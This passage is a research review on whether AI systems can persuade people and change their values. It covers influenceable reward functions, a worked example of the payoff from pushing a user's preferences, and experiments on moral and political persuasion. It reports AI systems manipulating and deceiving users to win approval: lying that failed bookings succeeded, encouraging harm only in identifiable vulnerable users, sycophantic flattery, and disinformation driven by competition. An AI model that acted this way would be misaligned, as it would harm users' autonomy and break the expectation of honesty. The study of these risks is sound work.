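The advantage could also come from the range of people an AI can imitate. Any one preacher or salesman fails to persuade most people, but most people have probably met someone who could persuade them. An AI that could imitate whichever human would be most persuasive to each listener would persuade more people than any single human could, without using a new technique. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes a bolder comparison, to an intelligent adult who talks a child into acting against the child's own interests. But children trust adults partly because they depend on them, so the adult's influence may come as much from that dependence as from intelligence.

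### Why sceptics doubt it

Barnes herself gives an evolutionary argument like Mercier's against easy manipulation. Some sceptics add that evolution prepared humans for contests of persuasion but not for mathematics, so machines should surpass people at persuasion much later than at mathematics. Deliberate attempts to change people's minds have a poor record. The CIA's mind-control programme, MKUltra, achieved little, although Barnes doubts that it was well run. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money both parties spent.

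Another objection is that words alone can do only so much. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* likens an AI that can only use words to a superb chess program that has to play with half its pieces and would lose to a mediocre human. It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Much human persuasion is also a kind of trade. An employer can offer money and status, and a car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car. A chatbot has little to offer except words, and people know they are talking to a machine.

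Famous persuaders may have owed much of their influence to their circumstances. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son. Others at court were not won over, and some of them murdered him. If charisma depends on reaching people at the right moment, an AI can't simply produce it on demand. But a chatbot may be better placed than Rasputin to reach people at such moments, since many turn to it when they are ill, lonely or facing a decision.

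*levels of superpersuasion* takes a sceptical view and rejects total control over behaviour, but it still allows for a system as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders that adapts its message to each of many people. Most of the disagreement is about feats such as talking someone into murder, and a person can lose their values through less dramatic persuasion. The woman already cares about her career, so an AI would only have to make her care about it somewhat more.

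*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do, even champion debaters. Until recently, sceptics could also say that this had not happened. The advantage vanished when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, and the study measured political opinions and donations, which are easier to change than values. AI's persuasiveness may still have limits. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) cites theories that human psychology sets hard limits to persuasion, and notes that AI persuades best in long, information-dense conversations, which people may rarely choose to have outside a study.

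Public persuasion also provokes opponents to respond, so a campaign's gains tend to shrink. In a private chat, no opponent responds unless the user goes looking for one.

The last objection, from some sceptics, is that giving an AI practice at changing people would probably be too expensive. A language model learns from text how people behave, but to learn which of its own words would change them, it needs to try things on real people and see what happens. However, companies that run chatbots already have conversations with real people, and users rate the answers for free.

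### A reward that the system can change

Training can produce an AI that persuades people even if the company never intended to build one. In reinforcement learning, a system tries responses, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The standard theory treats the scoring rule as fixed, so the reward depends only on the situation, what the system does and what happens next.

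When the score comes from a person's approval, it also depends on the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write it as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the next situation. The symbol θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action affects the next θ as well as the next situation. A reward is influenceable if it depends on a state of mind that the system can itself change. Such a system can earn more in two ways, by doing what the person wants or by changing what they want.

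Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he scores them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores them at +100. Over three steps the system gains 100 in total, so a system that plans at least that far ahead does best by converting him, even if it has no view of its own about conspiracy theories.

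θ covers a person's whole state of mind, so an influenceable reward need not involve values in the strict sense. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity, and values, which are the slowest to change. Approval rises in the same way whichever layer changes. Training would therefore tend to produce the easiest change first, which is more likely to be a better mood or a convenient belief than a new ranking of values.

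### Ten sessions with one user

An invented example shows how strong the incentive to change a user's preferences can be. A user has ten sessions with a chatbot and gives each one an approval score between 0 and 1. If the chatbot just helps her, she scores every session at 0.6. In the first session, it could instead push her towards wanting something it can supply more easily. The push annoys her and lowers her score for that session by 0.2. If it works, her preferences change and she scores every later session at 0.9. By her original values, those later sessions would be worth only 0.1 each.

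| | First session | Each of the next nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Push fails | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| Push works, scored by her new preferences | 0.4 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| Push works, scored by her original values | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Whether the chatbot should push her depends on which of her preferences count. If each session is scored by what she wants at the time, a successful push scores 8.5, compared with 6.0 for leaving her alone. If sessions are scored by her original values, a successful push scores only 1.3. Approval ratings reflect what she wants at the time, because after a successful push she rates the chatbot by her new values.

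Now suppose that she may resist, and that the push works with probability q. On her ratings at the time, it pays on average if

q × 8.5 + (1 − q) × 5.8 > 6.0

which simplifies to q > 0.2 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.07. Her resistance would have to succeed about 93% of the time to remove the incentive. The evidence that people are hard to fool does not establish anything like that rate for values. A person could shrug off nine pushes in ten, which most people would call strong-minded, and training would still favour pushing her.

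The AI would do better to try more than once to change the user's preferences. If she has an independent 90% chance of resisting each attempt, and each attempt lowers the AI's reward by 0.2, its expected reward is higher if it tries in the first session and, after failures, in the second and third. By the fourth, too few sessions remain to make up for the lost reward. She has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of resisting all three attempts, so more than a quarter of such users would end up with changed preferences.

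The longer the relationship lasts, the less often a push has to work to benefit the system. It has to work more than 67% of the time with two sessions, but only more than 0.7% of the time with a hundred. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the system can get a higher average reward in the long run after the change than the best it could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

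The incentive to push also depends on how much the user lowers her ratings in response. If the woman were annoyed enough to take off a full point in total, perhaps by marking down the next few sessions as well, the push would have to work 37% of the time to be worthwhile. Users who notice a push and mark it down therefore weaken the incentive to push other users too. The example assumes that users notice the push, but many of the influences discussed earlier work because they go unnoticed.

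Carroll and colleagues show that shortening an AI's planning horizon solves only part of the problem. A system that optimizes only for the current session would never accept the initial loss that some kinds of influence require, but other kinds bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that looks one step ahead will use it and one that looks further ahead may not. They note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning for its recommendations.

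### Whose preferences should the system serve?

Scoring everything by the user's original values removes the incentive to push in this example, because a failed push and a successful one both score worse than no push. But Carroll and colleagues show that this rule can also go badly wrong.

In one of their cases, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot kept serving those preferences indefinitely, it would go on encouraging the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar problem for personalised assistants, which try to satisfy the preferences they have already inferred and so miss later changes in the user or in society.

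An AI can change a person's original preferences even by serving them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant loyal to his ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him at it after he had become unhappy and no longer wanted it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Some use the person's preferences at each moment, at the start or at the end. Another uses the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. One of their own proposals allows an action only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. This rule forbids converting Bob, but it also forbids every other action in his case, because Bob before conversion and Bob after it disagree about anything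 the system might do. All eight rules either give the AI an incentive to influence people in ways they would object to, or make it too cautious to be of much use. Choosing between them depends on which changes of values are legitimate, which can't be determined mathematically.

A more modest approach limits the amount of influence without deciding which preferences are right. The July version of Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far the system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift over a longer period. Both are measured against how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. Both are needed because a cap on single steps alone would allow every one of Gandhi's 1% pills. The baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe what a user would have come to want without the system.

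### Models that learned from users' approval

Experiments can test whether real training would find such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

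The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the third, users were unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the fourth, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

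Not all real users would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of simulated users, only 2% of whom would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from the way they were described, and it encouraged harm only in them. In the terms of the ten-session example, q varies from person to person. Even if people resist very well on average, the few who don't have little protection if the system can recognise them.

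The usual remedies did not work well. Mixing in safety training data made little difference to the therapy model, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the total, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case this stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to slightly change what users wanted when their request was inconvenient to satisfy. For example, it talked them out of booking by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

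The experiment is limited because its users were all simulated and rated conversations as instructed, and because training covered only one or two exchanges at a time. Training on sequences of up to ten became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The models are also two years old and very small by today's standards, although larger ones from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved in the same way. Most importantly, the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit people's weaknesses for approval, but not that real people's values would change as a result.

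Some evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. Four years earlier, Barnes had warned against training on customers' ratings in this way.

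Everyone who used that update got the same flattering model, which helps explain why people noticed the problem within days. A model like the one in the therapy experiment would have behaved well with 98% of its users, so most testers would have noticed nothing wrong.

The episode also suggests that approval training mostly produces agreement, since agreeing with people is usually easier than changing them. A chatbot trained on the woman's approval would tend to praise her ambition if she leaned towards the job and her loyalty if she leaned towards staying. That would make her more certain of whichever priority was strongest when she asked. It would not push her towards the system's own value, as happens in the ten-session example, so it is poor evidence for that kind of influence. The praise could still harm her, because someone torn between two values can benefit from an adviser who argues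 the other side.

Later studies have looked more closely at how feedback changes a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the conditions under which a bias in people's ratings carries over into the reward used to train a model, and then into the model's behaviour. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that users with no special access could use a small amount of malicious feedback to plant false information in a model's answers to everyone else.

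Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

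## Do conversations with an AI change moral judgements and value priorities?

An AI that benefits from changing what people want can succeed only if talking to it changes people. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by having people consult chatbots on moral questions and recording what those people then answered. The chatbots changed people's answers, but it is less clear how long the changes lasted and whether people's values changed too.

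### Advice about the trolley problem

The first experiments used a single dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes advised against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the harder version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% of those who read its argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against.

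Most participants underestimated the influence of the advice. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes. But the judgements participants believed they would have made on their own also depended on which advice they had read.

To test whether the arguments in ChatGPT's answers explain the effect, the same researchers gave 1,269 people the bridge problem with either a full answer or just its one-sentence recommendation (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). With the arguments, 70% favoured pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 27% when it advised against it. Without them, the figures were 77% and 23%. People who followed the advice found it more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument did not make people more likely to follow it.

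Krügel and colleagues think that dilemmas are uncomfortable and that any advice offers an easy way out. This fits badly with Mercier's view that people change their minds only when they have a good argument or a trusted source, because participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority below the middle of the scale. But nothing depended on their answers, so they had little to lose by following a suggestion. People who adopt a verdict without reasons have also learned nothing that would make them weigh lives differently in another case.

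Neither experiment questioned participants again later. Both counted only those who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was (767 of 1,851 in the first experiment). This excluded people who had barely noticed the advice, so the effect across all participants was probably smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice worked much as an expert's did, but that some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those based on negative emotions.

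### Five minutes with a chatbot told to change a rating

A change in someone's moral judgement during a short survey may not last the day. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore questioned people again after two weeks. They recruited 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. The participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

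After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, the controls, it chatted about neutral topics such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants then rated the act again. The conversations were in Chinese, which the experimenter could not understand, so participants had little reason to worry about what the experimenter would think of them.

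If a person's first rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to try to make them more lenient by raising points such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure the wrongdoer was under and whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it was to try to make them stricter by raising foreseeable harm, the duties of the wrongdoer's role and the number of people affected. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot used questions and comparisons to persuade people, and it was told not to reveal which way it was pushing.

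| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who returned after two weeks and had experienced both kinds of push. Another 21 people returned but had experienced only the push for leniency, because they had rated all four acts they discussed at 5 or higher. Among all 47, the push for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later the average was 6.81.

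Teng and colleagues report immediate effect sizes of 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness. These are very large for a five-minute chat, partly because the spread of scores is narrow. Each score averages a person's ratings of up to four acts, all of which the person had first placed on the same side of the scale. The push for leniency moved people by half a point or less on a nine-point scale.

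Teng and colleagues had also chosen acts whose ratings they expected to shift easily. In a pilot study, people rated 80 acts and said how confident they were about each. The researchers picked eight with middling scores on both measures, so that ratings could move either way. The results therefore apply to acts that many people are unsure about and may not hold for someone's firmest convictions.

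### Did the ratings only drift back towards the middle?

Suppose a woman rates the manager at 8 because she has just quarrelled with her own boss, although on most days she would say 7. If she rates him again in two weeks, she will probably give a lower number, even if nobody has tried to persuade her. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move back toward the middle when people rate again, an effect called regression to the mean. In this experiment the starting rating decided which way the chatbot pushed, so any such drift would have looked like successful persuasion.

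The flat line for neutral chats does not rule this out, because it averages acts that started with high ratings and acts that started with low ones. If one control act drifts from 8 to 7.5 and another from 3 to 3.5, their average stays at 5.5. The paper's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for the acts the chatbot discussed, but counts rises as positive and falls as negative for the control acts. Drift therefore cancels out among the control acts but adds to the apparent persuasion on the discussed acts.

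The paper's supplement has a better check, separating control acts that started above 5 from those that started below. Minutes after the chats, ratings of the discussed acts had moved in both directions but ratings of the matching control acts had not, so the immediate change was more than drift. Some of it could still have come from people thinking about the act for another five minutes, since those in the control chats were thinking about pets. A chatbot that discussed the same acts without trying to persuade would have separated the effect of persuasion from that of extra thought.

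The evidence at two weeks is weaker. Among acts that started above 5, ratings of the control acts fell significantly between the second and third ratings, while ratings of the acts that the chatbot had pushed down stayed the same. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But ratings of the discussed acts had already fallen on the first day, so the control acts may just have caught up. Teng and colleagues do not report the comparison that would test this, which is between the two groups' total change from the first rating to the last. For acts that started below 5, the control ratings rose over the two weeks, and the difference between them and the ratings of the discussed acts was not significant.

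A short conversation changed people's moral judgements that day, but it is unclear whether it still had an effect two weeks later. The paper reports that the effect grew stronger over time, although the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the chats. The small further change is consistent with drift.

Participants also said how severely they would punish each wrongdoer. If the chatbot had changed how much they cared about fairness, it would probably have changed this too. On the day of the conversation, punishment moved slightly in the chatbot's direction (d = 0.31), but after two weeks punishment for the discussed acts no longer differed overall from the controls. The push for leniency never changed punishment significantly, and the push for strictness did so only at the later measurement. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions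 concerned only immorality and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate judgement. Even so, the effect was mostly confined to the question the chatbot targeted, so the chatbot seems more likely to have changed participants' judgements of those acts than their values.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The paper concludes that they were unaware of its influence, but it does not report asking them whether they had noticed any. In the ten-session example, pushing the user annoyed her, so training a system on approval would discourage it. Here, pushing seems to have made the chatbot little or no less likeable.

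### Two chatbots with opposite principles

A second experiment from the same month avoids the problem of drift. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. They randomly assigned 124 people to one of the two chatbots. Any drift in ratings would affect both groups equally, so it could not cause a difference between them.

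Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot, in about 49 exchanges per person, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

From these verdicts the researchers calculated two separate scores, using a method called process dissociation. In its usual form, half the dilemmas describe a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and the other half a harmful act that would not. A strict utilitarian rejects only the second kind, whereas someone who never accepts harm rejects both. If a person rejects a share h of the acts that do more good than harm, and a share k of those that do not, the scores are

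utilitarian inclination U = k − h

deontological inclination D = h ÷ (1 − U)

A person who rejects half of the beneficial harms and 90% of the other harms has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Someone can score high on both, and either score can change without the other.

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and left the other unchanged. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, about 59% and 74% of their initial size. A substantial part of each effect therefore persisted, although the abstract somewhat understates the decay by calling it slight.

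The evidence that a chatbot's moral influence can last two weeks is much firmer here than in the Hong Kong experiment. Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas three times, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. But in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the changes carried over to people's views of contested social and political policies. A leaning that appears across many cases is closer to a value than a judgement of one manager is. However, this leaning concerns how to choose when rules and results conflict, and someone could change how they do that while still ranking security, success and kindness as before.

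### Value priorities after talking to a neutral assistant

In all these experiments, the chatbot recommended something or argued for a position. Everyday assistants often just list considerations and leave the choice to the user. Rahman and colleagues tested whether listing considerations alone can shift people's value priorities.

Their 200 American participants each worked through three dilemmas that real people had posted online. One was the job offer in another city. In the second, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather insisted on law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for rent and for the care of a disabled sibling. Each dilemma set the person's own interests against their ties to others. After reading each one, participants wrote advice to the person and answered 19 of the 57 items in Schwartz's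 questionnaire, one for each of the 19 values, with different items each time.

An AI took part only in the second round. A quarter of the participants read the fixed text, and the rest talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions were to help participants think without recommending anything, and did not mention any values.

The main score was the weight people gave to values with a personal focus minus the weight they gave to values with a social focus. All four groups initially gave more weight to the social values, but after the conversations the three chatbot groups gave more weight to the personal ones. Their scores had moved further in that direction than the readers' scores, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37). These shifts are similar in size to those in the experiments reviewed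 by Russo and colleagues, in which researchers deliberately tried to change people's values.

Nearly all of the shift came from people rating self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power, higher for a few minutes. Their adjusted scores for self-transcendence, which includes caring for others, fell mostly because they rated other values higher. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence barely changed.

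By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the chatbot groups and the readers was close to zero. Most of the gap closed because the chatbot users moved back. About a third closed because the readers had also moved towards personal focus during the session, perhaps because of the dilemmas or the repeated questionnaires. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small remaining effect.

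It is uncertain why all three models moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models pass on the individualism of the Western cultures that shaped them, and cite many studies that found this slant in models' writing. But their experiment did not vary the models' values, so it could not test this. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and all three dilemmas came from people weighing their own plans against someone else's wishes. Spending longer on such a problem might by itself make personal goals more prominent.

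It is also unknown whether the shift changed anyone's advice. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation, overlapping with it more than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But the researchers did not record whether people recommended taking the job or staying, so priorities might have changed without changing the recommendation. Participants were also advising strangers. The woman with the job offer has much more at stake, which might make her think harder about what she wants or talk to the chatbot for longer.

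### Do people harden against an AI that opposes their values?

An AI that does not share people's values would undermine its own influence if they responded by holding their position more firmly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a backfire of this kind. In the study, 336 Americans rated how much the government should spend on defence, from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). Each person then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral. Afterwards, they answered the question again.

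All three chatbots were meant to use the same accurate facts and differ only in the values they appealed to. The paper describes these values as pacifism and fiscal conservatism, but under the instructions it prints, both persuasive chatbots were to appeal to fiscal conservatism. One was to stress lower deficits and the other to support essential spending.

Average support for spending fell by 0.44 points after people talked with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 points after the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 points after the one that argued for increases. Only the change after the chatbot that argued for increases differed significantly from the change after the neutral one, by 0.43 points (d of about 0.38).

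The backfire claim concerns people whose politics clashed with their chatbot's. Wise and colleagues say that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, and both groups hardened their positions. Their counts give a different impression when compared with those for the neutral chatbot.

| Group and chatbot | Raised spending | No change | Lowered spending |
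|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives, argued for cuts | 12 (34%) | 15 (43%) | 8 (23%) |
| 35 conservatives, neutral | 9 (26%) | 20 (57%) | 6 (17%) |
| 62 liberals, argued for increases | 23 (37%) | 32 (52%) | 7 (11%) |
| 68 liberals, neutral | 9 (13%) | 50 (74%) | 9 (13%) |

Twelve conservatives moved away from the position of the chatbot that argued for spending cuts, but nine moved in the same direction after a neutral chat. A difference of three people in groups this small could easily be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the twelve, because it describes eight of them as having "selected a lower spending preference", which would be a move towards the chatbot's position.

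The "over half of liberals" are the 32 who gave the same rating as before, which is resistance rather than backfire, because backfire means moving away from the persuader. Some of these 32 had already chosen the lowest rating, so they could not have moved further away. Wise and colleagues also looked for hardening in what people wrote, and one liberal said that the discussion had "crystalized" their thinking. But only seven liberals lowered their rating, a slightly smaller share than after the neutral chat, while 23 of the 62 moved towards the chatbot they might have been expected to reject.

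Other research would lead us to expect this. Backfire was very rare in the experiments that Mercier reviewed, and Wise and colleagues cite large replications, across dozens of disputed issues, in which factual corrections rarely backfired. They argue that a clash of values might provoke people more than a correction does. That is possible, and the chatbot did provoke some participants. One conservative swore at it repeatedly while it kept recommending money for schools. But Wise and colleagues' counts give little reason to think that such anger commonly hardens people's positions.

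The experiment could also have missed real backfire. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out because of connection errors, too few messages or an unfinished survey. If some of them left because the chatbot annoyed them, the study lost the people most likely to harden their views. It also covered only one topic and inferred people's values from their self-reported political position. The chatbot that argued for defence cuts appealed to a familiar conservative value, so it may have clashed with conservatives' opinions about defence more than with their values.

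### What the different measurements show

Moral leanings lasted for two weeks in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, while value priorities returned almost to normal within minutes in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Differences in design may explain this. The chatbots in the first experiment argued for moral principles over 20 dilemmas, whereas the neutral assistants in the second discussed one dilemma and took no side. Lyu and colleagues also used the same dilemmas in the later measurement, so people could remember their conclusions and the reasons for them. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma, which raised new considerations.

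The first experiment found a lasting change in moral judgements. The woman with the job offer could undergo such a change and still care about her partner as much as before. The second experiment found a shift in priorities that a questionnaire the next day would probably have missed, but that could have affected a choice made during the chat.

A change in a person's lasting values would have to show months later, in decisions unrelated to the conversation. This is difficult to measure because people's answers to values questionnaires vary from one occasion to the next even when no one is trying to influence them, as in the Dutch survey. An experiment would need many people and a control group to distinguish an AI's effect from this variation.

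Simulated people are not a substitute for real ones, though they would be quicker and cheaper to study. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had language models play about 1,200 people with value profiles taken from a worldwide survey, and ran some 4,000 conversations between them. Only 2–7% of the characters drifted from their values, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start, so the low drift rate is little evidence of how well real people keep theirs.

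In the experiments with real people described here, the longest follow-ups measured moral judgements about two weeks after the conversations. Participants who filled in Schwartz's questionnaire did so for the last time in the same session as their chat, a session that typically lasted about half an hour.

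## How far can an AI move opinions in an experiment?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure political opinions, which are attitudes rather than values. A person's opinion of a policy depends on both their values and what they believe the policy will do. Suppose a man supports a new railway because he cares about nature and expects trains to replace flights. A chatbot tells him that the line would drain a wetland, and he turns against it. This new information changes his opinion because he still cares about nature as much as he did before.

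Shifts in opinion show how well people resist an AI that is trying to persuade them. The method also matters, because an AI that persuades people with facts probably changes their values less than one that gets them to care about different things.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute and his colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

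Both the arguments and the conversation contribute to this effect. A single 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but a gap of three or four points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

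Hackenburg's team then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what made it more persuasive.

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Training it to persuade | Up to 51% |
| Telling it to give facts and evidence | 27% (from 8.3 to 10.6 points) |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.6 points |
| Giving it information about the user | 0.4 points |

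The most effective training used a second model as a judge. The researchers trained the judge on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the judge scored highest. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A government institute and a few universities could afford this training, though some sceptics had expected that giving an AI practice at changing people would be too expensive. The team estimated that an AI that combined the best model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and opponents by 26.1.

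Personalizing the arguments helped surprisingly little. The models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, but no method of personalization added more than a point. This is evidence against the idea that an AI would be much more persuasive if it tailored its arguments to each person. People seem to respond to political arguments in much the same way, whoever they are. However, the experiment did not test an assistant that has talked with someone for a year, which would have far more information than nine facts from a survey.

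### Facts worked better than appeals to values

Each model also received one of eight strategies. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which psychologists had thought promising, did worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing presents a policy as serving the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

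The models in this experiment may just have been bad at moral reframing. But if participants were persuaded mostly by facts, many of them were probably like the man with the railway, applying the values they already had to new information. That is somewhat reassuring, but a stream of facts can also change priorities, because someone who has read twenty claims about cost is likely to be thinking about money. The claims were also often wrong. When GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

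The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

Opinions about a candidate should be harder to move than opinions about an obscure policy, because most voters have already heard a lot about the candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before national elections in three countries. A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference from 0 (firmly for one) to 100 (firmly for the other). The table gives the distance between participants who talked to one candidate's chatbot and those who talked to the other's.

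| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The chatbots argued for opposing sides, so if they were equally effective, each moved people by about half the gap. The Canadian and Polish effects are therefore smaller than they look beside the 9.4 points in the British experiments. The American effect was small, probably because few voters in 2024 were still undecided about Donald Trump. Even so, the American chatbots opened a three-point gap in the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris, whereas Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. In Canada and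 Poland the gaps in voting intention were between six and ten points.

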